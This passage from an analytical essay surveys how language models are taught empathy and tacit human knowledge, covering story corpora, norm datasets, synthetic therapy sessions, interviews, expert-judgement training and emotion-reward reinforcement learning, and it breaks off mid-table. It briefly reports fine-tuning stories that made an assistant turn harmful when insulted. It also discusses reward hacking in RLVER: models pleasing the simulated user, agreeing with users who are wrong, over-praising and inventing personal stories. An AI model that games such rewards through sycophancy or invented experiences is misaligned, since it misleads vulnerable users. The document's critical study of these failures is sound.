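Language models have already trained on many stories, so adding a few thousand more will help only if they contain something the rest do not. The experiments on AI behaviour in the previous section provide one test. Besides using invented documents that stated the right choice and the reasons for it, Tice and colleagues added well-behaved AI systems to out-of-copyright novels and other old fiction. They produced 5,219 texts of roughly 169,000 tokens each, about 881 million tokens in total. The fiction reduced bad choices much less than the documents did. Tice and colleagues suggest that the documents contained more information about how an AI should behave, whereas in the fiction the AI was only part of a larger plot.

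Anthropic reports more success with fiction. According to its *Teaching Claude Why*, model-written stories about AI systems behaving admirably improved Claude's behaviour on tests that looked nothing like the stories, as did model-written documents about the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, according to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog.

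Anthropic also trained a model on a small set of chats in which the assistant advises a user about an ethical dilemma. This reduced the model's misbehaviour to zero in a test where the model itself faced the dilemma and could act on it. The company concludes that demonstrations of good behaviour are often not enough, and that its best methods also taught Claude to explain the reasons for it. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the results concern how an AI behaves. The company does not claim that the stories taught Claude anything about grief or friendship.

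Stories about people can affect a chatbot's behaviour too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on invented stories of 500 to 1,000 words in which human characters talk to each other, for example a helper and someone seeking help. Names and situations varied, but all the helpers in a set shared a habit. In one set, helpers start talking about bees if the other person tells them not to do something. In another, they become harmful after someone insults them, and the assistant trained on those stories did the same.

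This suggests that a model can learn how to behave from text about people, at least when a character's role resembles its own. A widow's diary may describe grief well but contain no such character. A nurse's account of sitting with the widow contains one, and so does a forum thread in which an impatient stranger tells her to pull herself together. Someone choosing stories for training would therefore need to consider how the helpers behave, as well as how accurately the stories depict the people who need help.

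### Collections of verdicts

Researchers can collect people's judgements directly instead of relying on a model to infer norms from stories. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) describes several such collections. Scruples contains 32,000 real anecdotes with verdicts from a Reddit forum. Social Chemistry 101 contains 292,000 situations that people have annotated with social norms and moral judgements. Delphi, a model that judges situations described in a phrase or a sentence, was trained on Social Chemistry 101 and several other collections. Its makers wanted it to recognise, for example, that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is not.

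Al Nahian and colleagues criticise Delphi because it gives a verdict without the principle behind it, and because much of its data came from forums like Reddit, whose users may be biased. A more basic objection is that averaging people's verdicts does not produce moral knowledge. Suppose 60 people out of 100 say a woman should tell her father that his memory is failing, and 40 say she should wait. A model trained on the majority verdict learns that she should tell him, but not why the 40 disagreed, even if they include everyone in the group who has looked after a parent with dementia.

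One reply is that such a model only describes what people think. According to Al Nahian and colleagues' 2021 paper, Scruples proposed treating the alignment of AI with human values as a matter of "descriptive ethics", in which an act counts as ethical if most people judge it so. This is reasonable for a program that has to avoid shocking people, but less helpful to the woman with the forgetful father, who already knows that people disagree and wants to know what would be best for him.

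People also disagree about why an action is right or wrong. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues asked crowdworkers which of 27 social principles each of 400 *Goofus & Gallant* scenes upheld or violated. Three people labelled each scene. Their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the scenes came from a strip written to teach small children simple lessons. The researchers found that people interpreted the principles differently and that one action could fit several.

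To make the labels more consistent, they gave GPT-4o written descriptions of the scenes, asked it about each one five times, kept the most frequent answers and had people check them. This probably makes the data easier to learn from. But people who are shown a plausible answer may accept it without thinking of the one they would have given, so the new labels may hide the disagreement without resolving it.

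### Conversations

Collections of support conversations are meant to show how to talk to a person in a given situation, which a verdict on the situation does not do. EmpatheticDialogues, from 2019, is an early example. In each conversation, one person describes an emotional situation from their life and the other responds in a way meant to acknowledge their feelings (Sreedar, Pillay and Patade, 2026, *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning*). ESConv, from 2021, also labels what the supporter is doing at each point, such as asking a question or making a suggestion.

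Sreedar and colleagues object that EmpatheticDialogues does not require a model to explain how a situation leads to a feeling, or why one reply is more empathetic than another. They tried to supply these explanations by generating therapy sessions in which GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, played both client and therapist. In the longer sessions, a supervising program checked every two turns whether the conversation had established a situation, feelings, their causes and a dilemma.

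The same model then turned the sessions into 3,013 multiple-choice questions, each with an answer and an explanation. 1,527 are about what someone feels and why, and 1,486 are about how to respond. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on these questions and tested the models on EmoBench. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Feelings, before | Feelings, after | Responses, before | Responses, after |
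|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.5 | 15.5 | 40.5 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.0 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 60.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 19.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.0 | 29.0 | 68.0 | 68.5 |

The paper's abstract gives Mistral's scores after training as 20.5 and 60.0, but the percentage gains in its conclusion match the table.

Llama and Mistral improved a great deal, while Qwen and Gemma barely changed. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored 13.0% on responses, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, possibly because it often failed to give a valid answer. Sreedar and colleagues mention that fine-tuning made the models more reliable at answering in the required format, so part of Llama's gain may have nothing to do with emotions. After training, Llama and Mistral still scored lower than Qwen had before training. If the invented sessions had contained much emotional knowledge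 that the models lacked, Qwen and Gemma should have improved clearly too.

The training questions also imitated the structure of the test, so the gains may not carry over to conversation. In the FACET results, models that did well on questions about emotions often wrote replies that people disliked.

### What happened to the rants

Real personal stories might contain more that is new to a model, but someone has to choose them. Jocelyn Shen and colleagues collected 1,568 stories for *Modeling Empathic Similarity in Personal Narratives* (2023). About a third came from Reddit and a college confessions forum, a third from crowdworkers, and the rest from transcripts of people talking about their lives and careers. Crowdworkers summarised each story's main event, emotion and moral. Pairs of raters then read ChatGPT summaries of two stories, because the full stories made the task too hard, and judged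 how far the narrators would empathise with each other.

The researchers used these ratings to train a program to find stories that a reader will identify with. In a test, 150 people wrote about their own lives and each read two stories in return, one chosen by this program and one by a program that matched stories by general similarity of meaning. They empathised slightly more with the story the trained program chose (by about a quarter of a standard deviation). The raters had agreed only slightly better than chance about which narrators would empathise, so it is encouraging that the program learned anything useful from their ratings.

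This use of stories avoids the problem of chatbots claiming experiences they have not had. If the program shows a widow another widow's story, the sentence "I lost my husband too" is true. The researchers say they do not endorse generating stories that mimic human experience.

However, they filtered the stories in much the same way that quality filters treat the web, on a smaller scale. They removed stories of fewer than five sentences or more than 500 words, and stories that an automatic filter flagged as toxic. They acknowledged that the toxicity filter might remove meaningful stories and introduce bias, but preferred to leave out anything potentially harmful. From the rest, they chose stories that had no excessive profanity or explicit sexual content, and that had a "concrete resolution", to avoid rants. They also corrected obvious grammatical errors.

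These choices are understandable, particularly for stories that strangers will read. But a man whose brother has stopped speaking to him may have no resolution to report, and he may swear when he tells the story. The morals that annotators found in the final collection fall into four themes: motivation and encouragement, overcoming and resilience, happiness and fulfilment, and social support and gratitude. All four are uplifting, although depression was the largest theme among the emotions. Asking people for a moral probably encourages this, and so does choosing stories in which things get resolved. A model trained on the collection could learn much more about how people recover than about how they live with something that does not get better.

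### Real and invented feelings

Riedl told Science Friday that he would rather not choose stories by hand, because this might unintentionally reinforce some behaviour. He would instead let the computer find what is useful in everything. This keeps the rants, but also the prejudice and cruelty that led other researchers to choose by hand. Frazier and colleagues, for instance, removed racist or misogynistic plots from the old handbook.

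A forum post about a real quarrel is more authentic than most of the other material. The authenticity of crowdworkers' stories is less certain, since those that Shen and colleagues drew on include imagined events as well as remembered ones. *Goofus & Gallant* reflects what its editors sincerely wanted American children to learn, but no real child behaves as consistently well as Gallant. In a collection of norms, the situation may be real, but the person judging it has usually never met anyone involved. The therapy sessions from Sreedar and colleagues have no real client.

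The invented sessions can cover situations that are rare elsewhere, because researchers can ask for them. Sreedar and colleagues varied age, occupation, culture, type of relationship and way of coping, but they could ask only for what they thought of. Their shorter sessions drew on six mixtures of emotions, such as relief with guilt and love with resentment, and the software discarded any question whose emotion was not on an approved list. Collections of norms cover far more situations but contain little detail about each. For example, Social Chemistry 101 may well have an entry about a man who forgets an anniversary, but the entry cannot include what his wife knows about him.

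Consent is simplest for the comic strip, because its publisher gave permission. Shen and colleagues scraped their stories from the internet. People who post on a forum called "off my chest" presumably want strangers to read what they write, but they might not agree to its use in training a model. Invented therapy sessions expose nobody's secrets, which matters because real transcripts are very private.

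The drawback is that model-written emotion may recycle clichés. Sreedar and colleagues did not measure this, but their method makes it likely, since one small model wrote the client's feelings, the therapist's reply and the explanation of why the client felt that way. If the model tends to make every widow say that she is taking things one day at a time, generating more sessions with widows will not add variety. The researchers checked 50 of the questions by hand, and two of them largely agreed on whether the answers and explanations were appropriate. Clichés would pass that check because they are nearly always appropriate. A better check would mix invented sessions with real ones from consenting clients, ask experienced therapists to tell them apart, and count how many different things the clients in each group say about the same kind of loss.

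## Drawing unwritten knowledge out of people

Stories, verdicts and invented therapy sessions mostly contain things that someone has already written or that a model can already produce. Researchers can also make new records of what people know by asking them to talk, asking them to choose between options, or watching what they do. Records of choices and actions depend less on how well people can explain what they know. An interview with the nurse would produce her account of how she calms patients, which may be incomplete or wrong, as people's accounts of how they ride bicycles often are. The record from each method may therefore contain the knowledge itself or only what people can say about it.

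### Two-hour interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a model can learn about someone from a long conversation. The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, and a voice program interviewed each one for about two hours. The program followed a script that sociologists had written for an earlier project. It asked for the person's life story, including childhood, family and relationships, and then for their views on subjects such as policing. It also made up its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would.

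The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They took a personality test and played five games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Two weeks later they did all of this again, because people do not always give the same answer twice, and a model can hardly be expected to predict them better than they predict themselves. The main measure takes this into account:

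normalised accuracy = (share of a person's answers that the model matches) / (share that the person repeats two weeks later)

In the 2024 version of the study, GPT-4o matched 68.85% of people's survey answers, and people repeated 81.25% of their own answers when asked again. The ratio of the two is 0.85. It fell to 0.71 when the model knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology.

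A 2026 revision repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, after removing 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The table shows the raw results. The error in the games is the average distance between the predicted and the real choice on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| What the model knew about the person | Survey answers matched, % | Correlation with personality scores | Error in money games |
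|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| *The same person two weeks later* | *79.5* | *0.95* | *0.21* |

Adding the interviews to demographic facts improved the model's performance on the survey by nine percentage points, but so did adding answers to other survey questions. This result is probably a better guide than that of the 2024 version, which reported a clear advantage for interviews over questionnaires. The 2024 version compared them on only 100 participants, used an older model, and withheld more of the survey answers. The model did best when given both interviews and survey answers, so the two contain partly different information.

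The interviews and surveys also made the simulations less generic. Given only demographic facts, Claude matched the real person's answers 61% of the time and matched the generic answers it gave with no information about the person 75% of the time. Given the interview and survey answers, it matched the person 73% of the time and the generic answers 64%. The model had gained relational knowledge in a modest sense, since it had information about a particular person that would not be true of most others.

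People could easily state nearly all of this knowledge. When the researchers replaced each transcript with bullet points, which removed the person's way of speaking, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Deleting 80% of the transcript at random lowered it to 67.1%. In the interviews, participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave the model grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The participants could have written all this down years earlier but had no reason to, so it was tacit only in the shallowest of Collins's senses.

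In the money games, the interviews did not help. All the prompted simulations did about as well as guessing the average choice, which gives an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money is at stake. Another possible explanation is that the interviews contained the relevant information but the model used it badly. Claude's predictions were too close to the choices that earn the most money, much as GPT-4o's were when it predicted gambles, and the interviews did not reduce this bias. The researchers also trained an open model on participants' own answers. Its error was 0.24 with interviews and surveys and 0.25 with demographic facts alone, which suggests that the transcripts contain little about how generous someone will be. This evidence is weak, though, because the trained models gave almost everyone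 the same answer.

Comparing the model with people who know the participants would be more informative. If a husband can predict his wife's choices in the games better than a model given her transcript, he knows something about her that did not come out in two hours of talking.

The participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games, and they knew that the interviewer was a program. They agreed only to academic use of what they said. This restriction has become more important since three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, and a fourth acquired shares in it. The researchers say that nobody has used the interviews commercially or will do so. Even careful consent covers only the person who gives it. For example, a woman who describes her divorce also describes her former husband, who has not consented.

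*InterviewSim* (2026) simulates real people from interviews that are already public, which avoids the cost of new interviews and makes it easier to cover many people. But it brings back the original problem, because people tell journalists only what they are willing to see in print. They also did not agree to be simulated when they gave the interviews.

Interviews can also find knowledge scattered among many people. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that asks a company's employees what the columns in a data table mean. It starts with junior staff, follows up when someone suggests a colleague who might know more, and criticises its own draft to decide what to ask next. It acquired complete knowledge of the table in 94.9% of 864 trials, sometimes without speaking to the only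 specialist. But language models played all the employees, and the researchers had given them the facts in words beforehand. The trials therefore show that the program can find out who knows something, but not that it can help people express knowledge they have never managed to put into words.

### Asking which value is wiser

A life story may reveal little about how someone would advise a friend, so Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, ask about advice directly. They think most attempts to collect values produce either slogans or single words such as "honesty", which people understand differently. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for more than practical reasons. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs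 it to be open and may also want it to suit an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses a value.

Their method is called Moral Graph Elicitation. One of their examples is a question to a chatbot from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and wants to know what to do. The method works as follows:

1. A second chatbot interviews participants about what matters in answering her. If someone replies with a slogan, it asks about a meaningful choice they have made themselves and what they paid attention to when they made it.
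2. It drops the merely practical considerations and keeps those that the participant sees as part of living well.
3. It writes these on a "values card" with a title and a short summary. One criterion from a real participant was whether the answer helps the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. Another was whether it encourages her to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda.
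4. Participants compare two cards and say which value is wiser for this situation. One value counts as wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, for instance because it clarifies what was really important about the other.
5. The judgements form a "moral graph", in which each link records a situation, two cards, and which of them people considered wiser.

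Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three questions chosen to be divisive. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top of the graph, although nobody had designated these people as experts.

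This improves on averaging people's verdicts. In the earlier example of the woman whose father is losing his memory, people who had looked after a parent with dementia could use values cards to describe what they had learned to look out for, and others might recognise this as wiser than their own first thought. But the method depends on people recognising wisdom they lack. They seem likely to recognise it in advice such as "find out what he has already noticed", but less likely to in advice that sounds wrong until they have been through the experience themselves.

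The interview covers what people paid attention to, the part of a skill that Polanyi thought they could report. Cues they relied on without attending to them, such as a hesitation in a friend's voice, are unlikely to appear on a card. The chatbot also drafts the wording, and participants may approve a fluent description of a value slightly different from their own. The approval figures show that people liked the process, but they don't show that the winning values lead to better advice. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to later work.

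### Investors' choices

People who cannot explain a judgement can usually still make it, so a model can learn from their decisions. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, describes the large hedge fund's attempt to do this. Its analysts sort through news, research reports and emails for anything that might affect an investment. They consider an article about Donald Trump's threat of new tariffs on China relevant to American markets, but not one about his insistence that Greenland is his. The firm says its investors find such decisions trivial but struggle to explain them.

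The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, where an answer is correct if it agrees with the firm's investors. Qwen3 is an open model that the firm trained with help from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company.

| Model | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT, told only what the task is | about 50 |
| Best of the general models, with improved instructions | 78.2 |
| Qwen3 before training | 44.8 |
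| Qwen3 after standard training | 73.5 |
| Qwen3 after the firm's final training method | 84.7 |

Bridgewater reports that better prompts raised the general models' accuracy from about 50% to the mid-70s, so most of the improvement to 85% came from knowledge that the experts could put into words once they had a reason to. News reports tend to compare the 50% with the 85%, and Sarah O'Connor's Financial Times column *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* says that writing better prompts did not work.

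In one of the changes, the experts suggested sorting articles into three groups instead of two: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. A small company's first sale of shares, for example, is clearly financial news, but it rarely interests an investor who follows whole economies. The models did better after this change. The original instructions had left out the distinction, presumably because every investor at the firm took it for granted.

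The remaining gap of 6.5 percentage points is a better estimate of what the experts knew but could not say, though other things probably contributed. With standard training, Qwen3 did worse than the best general model with good instructions. It overtook that model only after the engineers changed how they grouped the examples and adjusted its weights, so part of the gain came from better engineering. Three of the six tasks also involve finding or recognising boilerplate, such as identifying where the standard text at the end of an email begins, which does not seem to require much taste.

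Experts did not make all the decisions in the training data, either. Bridgewater first bought labels from non-experts, but models trained on them performed poorly because many of the labels were wrong. To save its experts' time, the firm trained a model on these labels, ran it on the same documents, and sent the experts only those where the model's label differed from the original. If the non-experts made the same mistake consistently, the model would have learned to make it too, so its labels would have matched theirs and no expert would have seen those documents.

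Both companies have an interest in the result. Bridgewater sells investment judgement and argues that private expertise gives a firm an advantage that general models lack. It discloses in its notice to readers that the pay of those responsible for the report depends partly on the firm's revenues. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, a version of the same report, promotes Tinker, the company's training service. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the numbers come from the companies' own evaluation.

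A similar experiment with nurses would be easy to design. They could read short descriptions of patients and choose the better of two opening remarks, without giving reasons. Their choices might contain knowledge that no nurse can state, but only about what the descriptions include. If a description leaves out the patient's folded blanket and hurried answer, the nurse cannot respond to them, and the model cannot learn that she would have. A model trained on these choices would also learn the nurses' prejudices. Bridgewater measured agreement with its investors, not whether the articles they picked led to better investments. Agreement with nurses would likewise not show that patients felt better.

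### Rules inferred from tutors' replies

Experts leave another kind of record by doing their jobs. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could work out experts' unstated rules from such a record and teach them to beginners. Their data came from online maths lessons for children in the first five grades. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake, such as answering 99 to 6 × 9 + 2. Earlier researchers had collected 700 of these excerpts, each with the novice tutor's original reply, and asked experienced maths teachers how they would have replied instead. They had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step guide.

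Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the excerpts, with both replies to each, to GPT-4o and asked it to extract the expert teachers' way of thinking. It produced an eight-step guide. The second step is to acknowledge the child's effort, even if the answer is wrong, and the last is to end with encouragement.

The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored maths. Some of them read a guide, and all of them wrote replies to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below that of the experienced teachers, based on 456 participants.

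| Guide that the novices read | Points below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without seeing any lessons | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the lessons, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Three-step guide from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the lessons, with any number of steps | −0.09 |

Novices who read the eight-step guide scored about as well as the experts, and about half a point better than novices who read the experts' own explanation. Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's view of tacit knowledge. GPT-4o's replies to the children also scored higher with the guide than with the experts' explanation. Newer Claude models gave similar results when they did the whole task, but Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, extracted nothing useful.

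The two guides differed mostly on caring, where the novices with GPT-4o's guide gained 0.82 points. The difference in usefulness was too small to be statistically reliable. About 60% of replies from novices with the eight-step guide opened with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% from novices whose guide GPT-4o had written without seeing any lessons.

The experts probably didn't find this hard to put into words. The guide from the interviews mentions encouraging and motivating the child, but only among ten strategies and ten intentions that the tutor has to choose from. "Begin by acknowledging the effort" is much easier for a beginner to follow. When Cho and colleagues limited GPT-4o's guide to three steps, no step was specifically about caring, and the advantage over the experts' guide disappeared. The novices may have benefited more from a clearer list than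 from any hidden knowledge.

In a further test, the researchers had GPT-4o reply to the children using general tips on correcting students from two university websites. These replies scored about as high overall as those based on the eight-step guide, and one set of tips did significantly better for caring, so that part of the experts' knowledge was already public. For usefulness, however, the eight-step guide from the lessons beat the general tips by 0.4 and 0.6 points. This is better evidence that GPT-4o had found something specific to teaching maths, such as how to lead a child to the mistake without giving the answer away.

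The scores deserve some caution. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of the replies, and their rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. No child read any of the replies. A child who hears "Great job" after every wrong answer may soon stop believing it, which a score for a single message cannot show.

A guide that works may also differ from the one the experts follow. GPT-4o found rules that fit the experts' replies, but other rules might fit equally well, just as a program might tell cats from dogs by their ears or by their pupils. This doesn't matter to a beginner who only wants to reply well, but it matters more when the rules conflict on a new case.

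The method suits tutoring by text because the child receives only the written message. A nurse's notes, by contrast, might record only that she sat with a patient for ten minutes before his operation. A model could infer from many such notes that good nurses sit with frightened patients, but the notes would not show how she knew he was frightened.

### Why workers might refuse

Experts may also have little reason to cooperate with these methods. O'Connor compares them with the work of Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer of the early twentieth century. Taylor believed that factory workers had learned a great deal by word of mouth or personal observation, and he sent managers with stopwatches to record what they knew. The managers then told each worker what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Workers hated losing their discretion, and some went on strike.

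In her view, a company that wants its staff to train an AI system needs their consent and active help, which gives experienced workers more bargaining power than they might expect. They could gain better tools, more interesting work and higher pay. They could also lose their jobs to the system, and if that would be the result, they would be safer keeping their knowledge to themselves and continuing to charge for it by the hour. She expects companies to struggle if their staff do not trust them.

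This applies more to Bridgewater's method, which required experts to label documents, than to the method Cho and colleagues used. Many employers already hold years of their staff's emails, support chats and case notes, and a model can infer rules from these without anyone's active help. Cho and colleagues present this as a benefit, since companies lose expertise when experienced employees leave. But it also makes an employee's bargaining power depend on how much of her skill the records contain. If she tutors by text chat, they already contain most of it. An employer would still have to ask a carer who calms people with dementia by touch and tone of voice, because very little of what she does is recorded.

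### Recordings of conversation

Recordings can capture some of what a transcript loses. CANDOR is a research collection of video calls between strangers, who afterwards answered questions about how the conversation went. Meta's Seamless Interaction dataset contains recordings of people talking face to face. Both preserve pauses, interruptions, laughter and changes of expression. A model trained on the recordings could in principle learn from these cues as well as from the words.

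Participants in the interviews by Park and colleagues spoke aloud for two hours, but software transcribed their speech and the simulations used only the text, so their tone of voice was lost. Tone might have added little to predictions of survey answers, since bullet-point summaries did almost as well as the full transcripts. It would probably matter more for judging whether a participant had got over a divorce she was describing.

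A recording contains the signs of a feeling but not necessarily what they mean. If a man looks away while his sister is talking, a viewer still has to decide whether he is bored, ashamed or watching the door. The sister may know at once because she has seen him do it for thirty years. Asking questions after the conversation helps, as in CANDOR, but the answers are again limited to what people can report. A better record would include what happened next, such as whether he rang her the following day. A model could then learn which signs predict an estrangement without anyone naming the feeling.

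People also behave differently when they know they are being recorded, and strangers on a video call have no shared history to draw on. The conversations that would teach a model most about close relationships, such as a couple arguing about money or a father telling his children that he is ill, are also the ones people have most reason to keep private. Both members of the couple would have to agree to the recording, and either might regret it after the argument. Removing names offers little protection when the recording includes faces and voices. Researchers could let participants review each recording and delete it before anyone else hears it, but people would probably delete their worst moments, and the remaining collection would again make people look kinder than they are.

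Individual consent is not always sufficient. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance cover collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under them, some knowledge belongs to a people and not only to the person who tells it, so an elder's signature on a consent form would not settle whether a developer may train a model on a story she has recorded. Her community would also have a say in whether the recording should exist, who may use it and what the community receives in return.

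Language models make this kind of control difficult. An archive can enforce a community's rules about who may hear a story and when by refusing requests, but a general chatbot trained on the story might repeat it to anyone at any time. Removing a story from a trained model is also hard, so a community that changes its mind may have no practical way to withdraw it. A community that wants the benefits of a model could keep the recordings itself and let a program search them under the community's rules, without releasing them for training.

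## Rewarding empathy in training and what it costs

A collection of support conversations gives a model replies to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and learns from their scores. This could in principle teach it a way of comforting people that nobody has written down, provided that good replies score higher than bad ones.

### Why grief is harder to score than algebra

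Reinforcement learning has worked best in mathematics and coding, because a program can check the results. It can compare the model's answer with the known solution to an equation, or run the model's code against a set of tests. Checking takes little compute and is seldom wrong, so the model can make an enormous number of attempts. Developers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

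Suppose a widow writes that she still lays the table for two. A good reply might ask what her husband liked to eat, or suggest that she invite her sister on Sundays, but there is no answer key for which is better for her. She may like a reply one day that would irritate her another, and she won't score ten thousand attempts. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Social-R1* that a social situation allows several interpretations depending on the context, so nobody can verify reasoning about it as they would a calculation.

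Researchers have tried to work around this by having a program play the widow, or by training models on social questions that have agreed answers.

### A simulated user with a mood

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, had a language model play the user. RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards, and it works as follows:

1. DeepSeek-V3 receives a character to play, with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. For example, a user might ask for advice about a quarrel but really want to hear that it was unfair.
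2. The model in training replies to the user's message.
3. DeepSeek works out how the user would react, writes down the user's private thoughts, and raises or lowers an emotion score between 0 and 100.
4. It then writes the user's next message to fit the new score.
5. The conversation continues until the user's goal is met, the score falls to zero or ten turns have passed.
6. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the whole conversation, so a score of 80 earns 0.8. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make replies like those in the well-rewarded conversations more likely.

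The researchers wrote 500 scenarios about topics such as academic stress and quarrels, and trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. Some versions had to write out their reasoning before each reply, and received no reward if they left it out. The researchers also compared two training algorithms. PPO limits how much each update can change the model, while GRPO has the model attempt the same conversation several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The table gives the average final emotion scores and the percentage of correct answers in mathematics and coding.

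| Model | Emotional support | Casual chat | Mathematics, % | Coding, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 |
| PPO, no reasoning | 61.7 | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 |
| PPO, with reasoning | 79.2 | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 |
| GRPO, no reasoning | 68.3 | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 |
| GRPO, with reasoning | 72.0 | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 80.9 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 83.3 | – | – |

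Before training, 76% of the support conversations ended with a score below 10, compared with 9% for the best trained version. Mathematics scores fell by at most 2.6 percentage points, and coding scores rose slightly. A small model can therefore become much better at this test while keeping its other skills. However, the trained model matched GPT-4o only in the kind of conversation it had practised, and remained 19 points behind in casual chat.

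Reasoning before replying helped with both algorithms. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that versions without it tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you", which would suit almost any unhappy person.

### Pleasing the simulator

Wang, Ma and colleagues call the reward verifiable because DeepSeek derives each change in the score from the character and the conversation, and outputs its reasoning. But the score is still one language model's estimate of how a person would feel, whereas the answer to a sum is right or wrong whoever marks it. If DeepSeek scores replies as though every bereaved person wants to talk about the death, the model in training will be rewarded for encouraging such talk and will learn to do it. The test would not reveal the mistake, because DeepSeek simulates the user there too.

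DeepSeek-V3 may well have such gaps, since its judgements about the dialogue from *Friends* were almost unrelated to people's, although that measure was noisy. In RLVER's favour, Wang, Ma and colleagues report that the emotion score correlates strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. This is reassuring about conversations with ordinary models, but training favours any reply that raises the score, including replies a real person would dislike.

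The results also depend on the simulated user's personality. The researchers created a stricter, more reserved user, who accepted 33.1% of the model's ways of helping, compared with 52.4% for the original. With this user, the best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. A model trained with the reserved user from the start scored only 44.7 with that user. The researchers suggest that such a user gives a model too little feedback to learn from early in training. The patient who tells his nurse that he is fine is similarly reserved, so the method may work worst with people whose feelings are hardest to read.

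DeepSeek also labelled what the models did in each reply. As training went on, the models praised users more and used more of what the researchers call deep empathy, which rose more than eightfold in the best model, while advice stayed rare. The deep empathy category includes understanding a person's hidden intention, but also telling a story about oneself, which a chatbot would have to invent. The training instructions may encourage this, since they tell the model that it is chatting with a friend and should improve the friend's mood or become closer to them.

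Wang, Ma and colleagues checked whether the models had just learned to write longer replies, and found that they had not. Models could also raise their score by agreeing with users who are in the wrong, and tests of mathematics and coding would not detect this.

### Rewarding the steps before the reply

A reply can be kind but based on a misreading of the person, so *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model's reasoning as well as its final reply. Before replying, the model identifies the person's problem and the stage of the conversation, infers the person's emotional state, and chooses a strategy, such as asking a further question. About a third of the examples include a photograph of the person's face, so the model can also use facial expressions, which a transcript would omit.

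The researchers took conversations from public collections and had GPT-4o write the three steps and an alternative reply. Twenty trained annotators then marked each step as right or wrong and compared the alternative with the original reply, producing 21,868 labels across 5,467 conversations. The researchers trained a second model on these labels to judge responses during reinforcement learning. It gives half a point for each correct step, half a point if the reply is at least as good as the reference reply, and one point if no part is missing. The reasoning can therefore earn up to three times as many points as the reply.

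Models trained like this tend to repeat themselves, so the researchers reduce the reward *r* for a repetitive answer:

adjusted reward = *r* / [(1 + *τ* × *s*₁)(1 + *τ* × *s*₂)]

Here *s*₁ is the answer's average similarity to earlier messages in the conversation, and *s*₂ is its average similarity to the model's other attempts. The factor *τ* is close to 1 for long answers and close to 0 for very short ones, so that a reply like "goodbye" is not penalized. A long answer scoring 3 points, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.6, would keep 1.25 points.

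The table shows results from different points in the model's training. The emotion score comes from a simulated user like RLVER's, played by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. These two models also graded the conversations in a separate test of emotional support.

| Stage of training | Emotion score | Conversations that failed, % | Average grade for support | Grade for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B before training | 72.5 | 16.5 | 84.2 | 98.8 |
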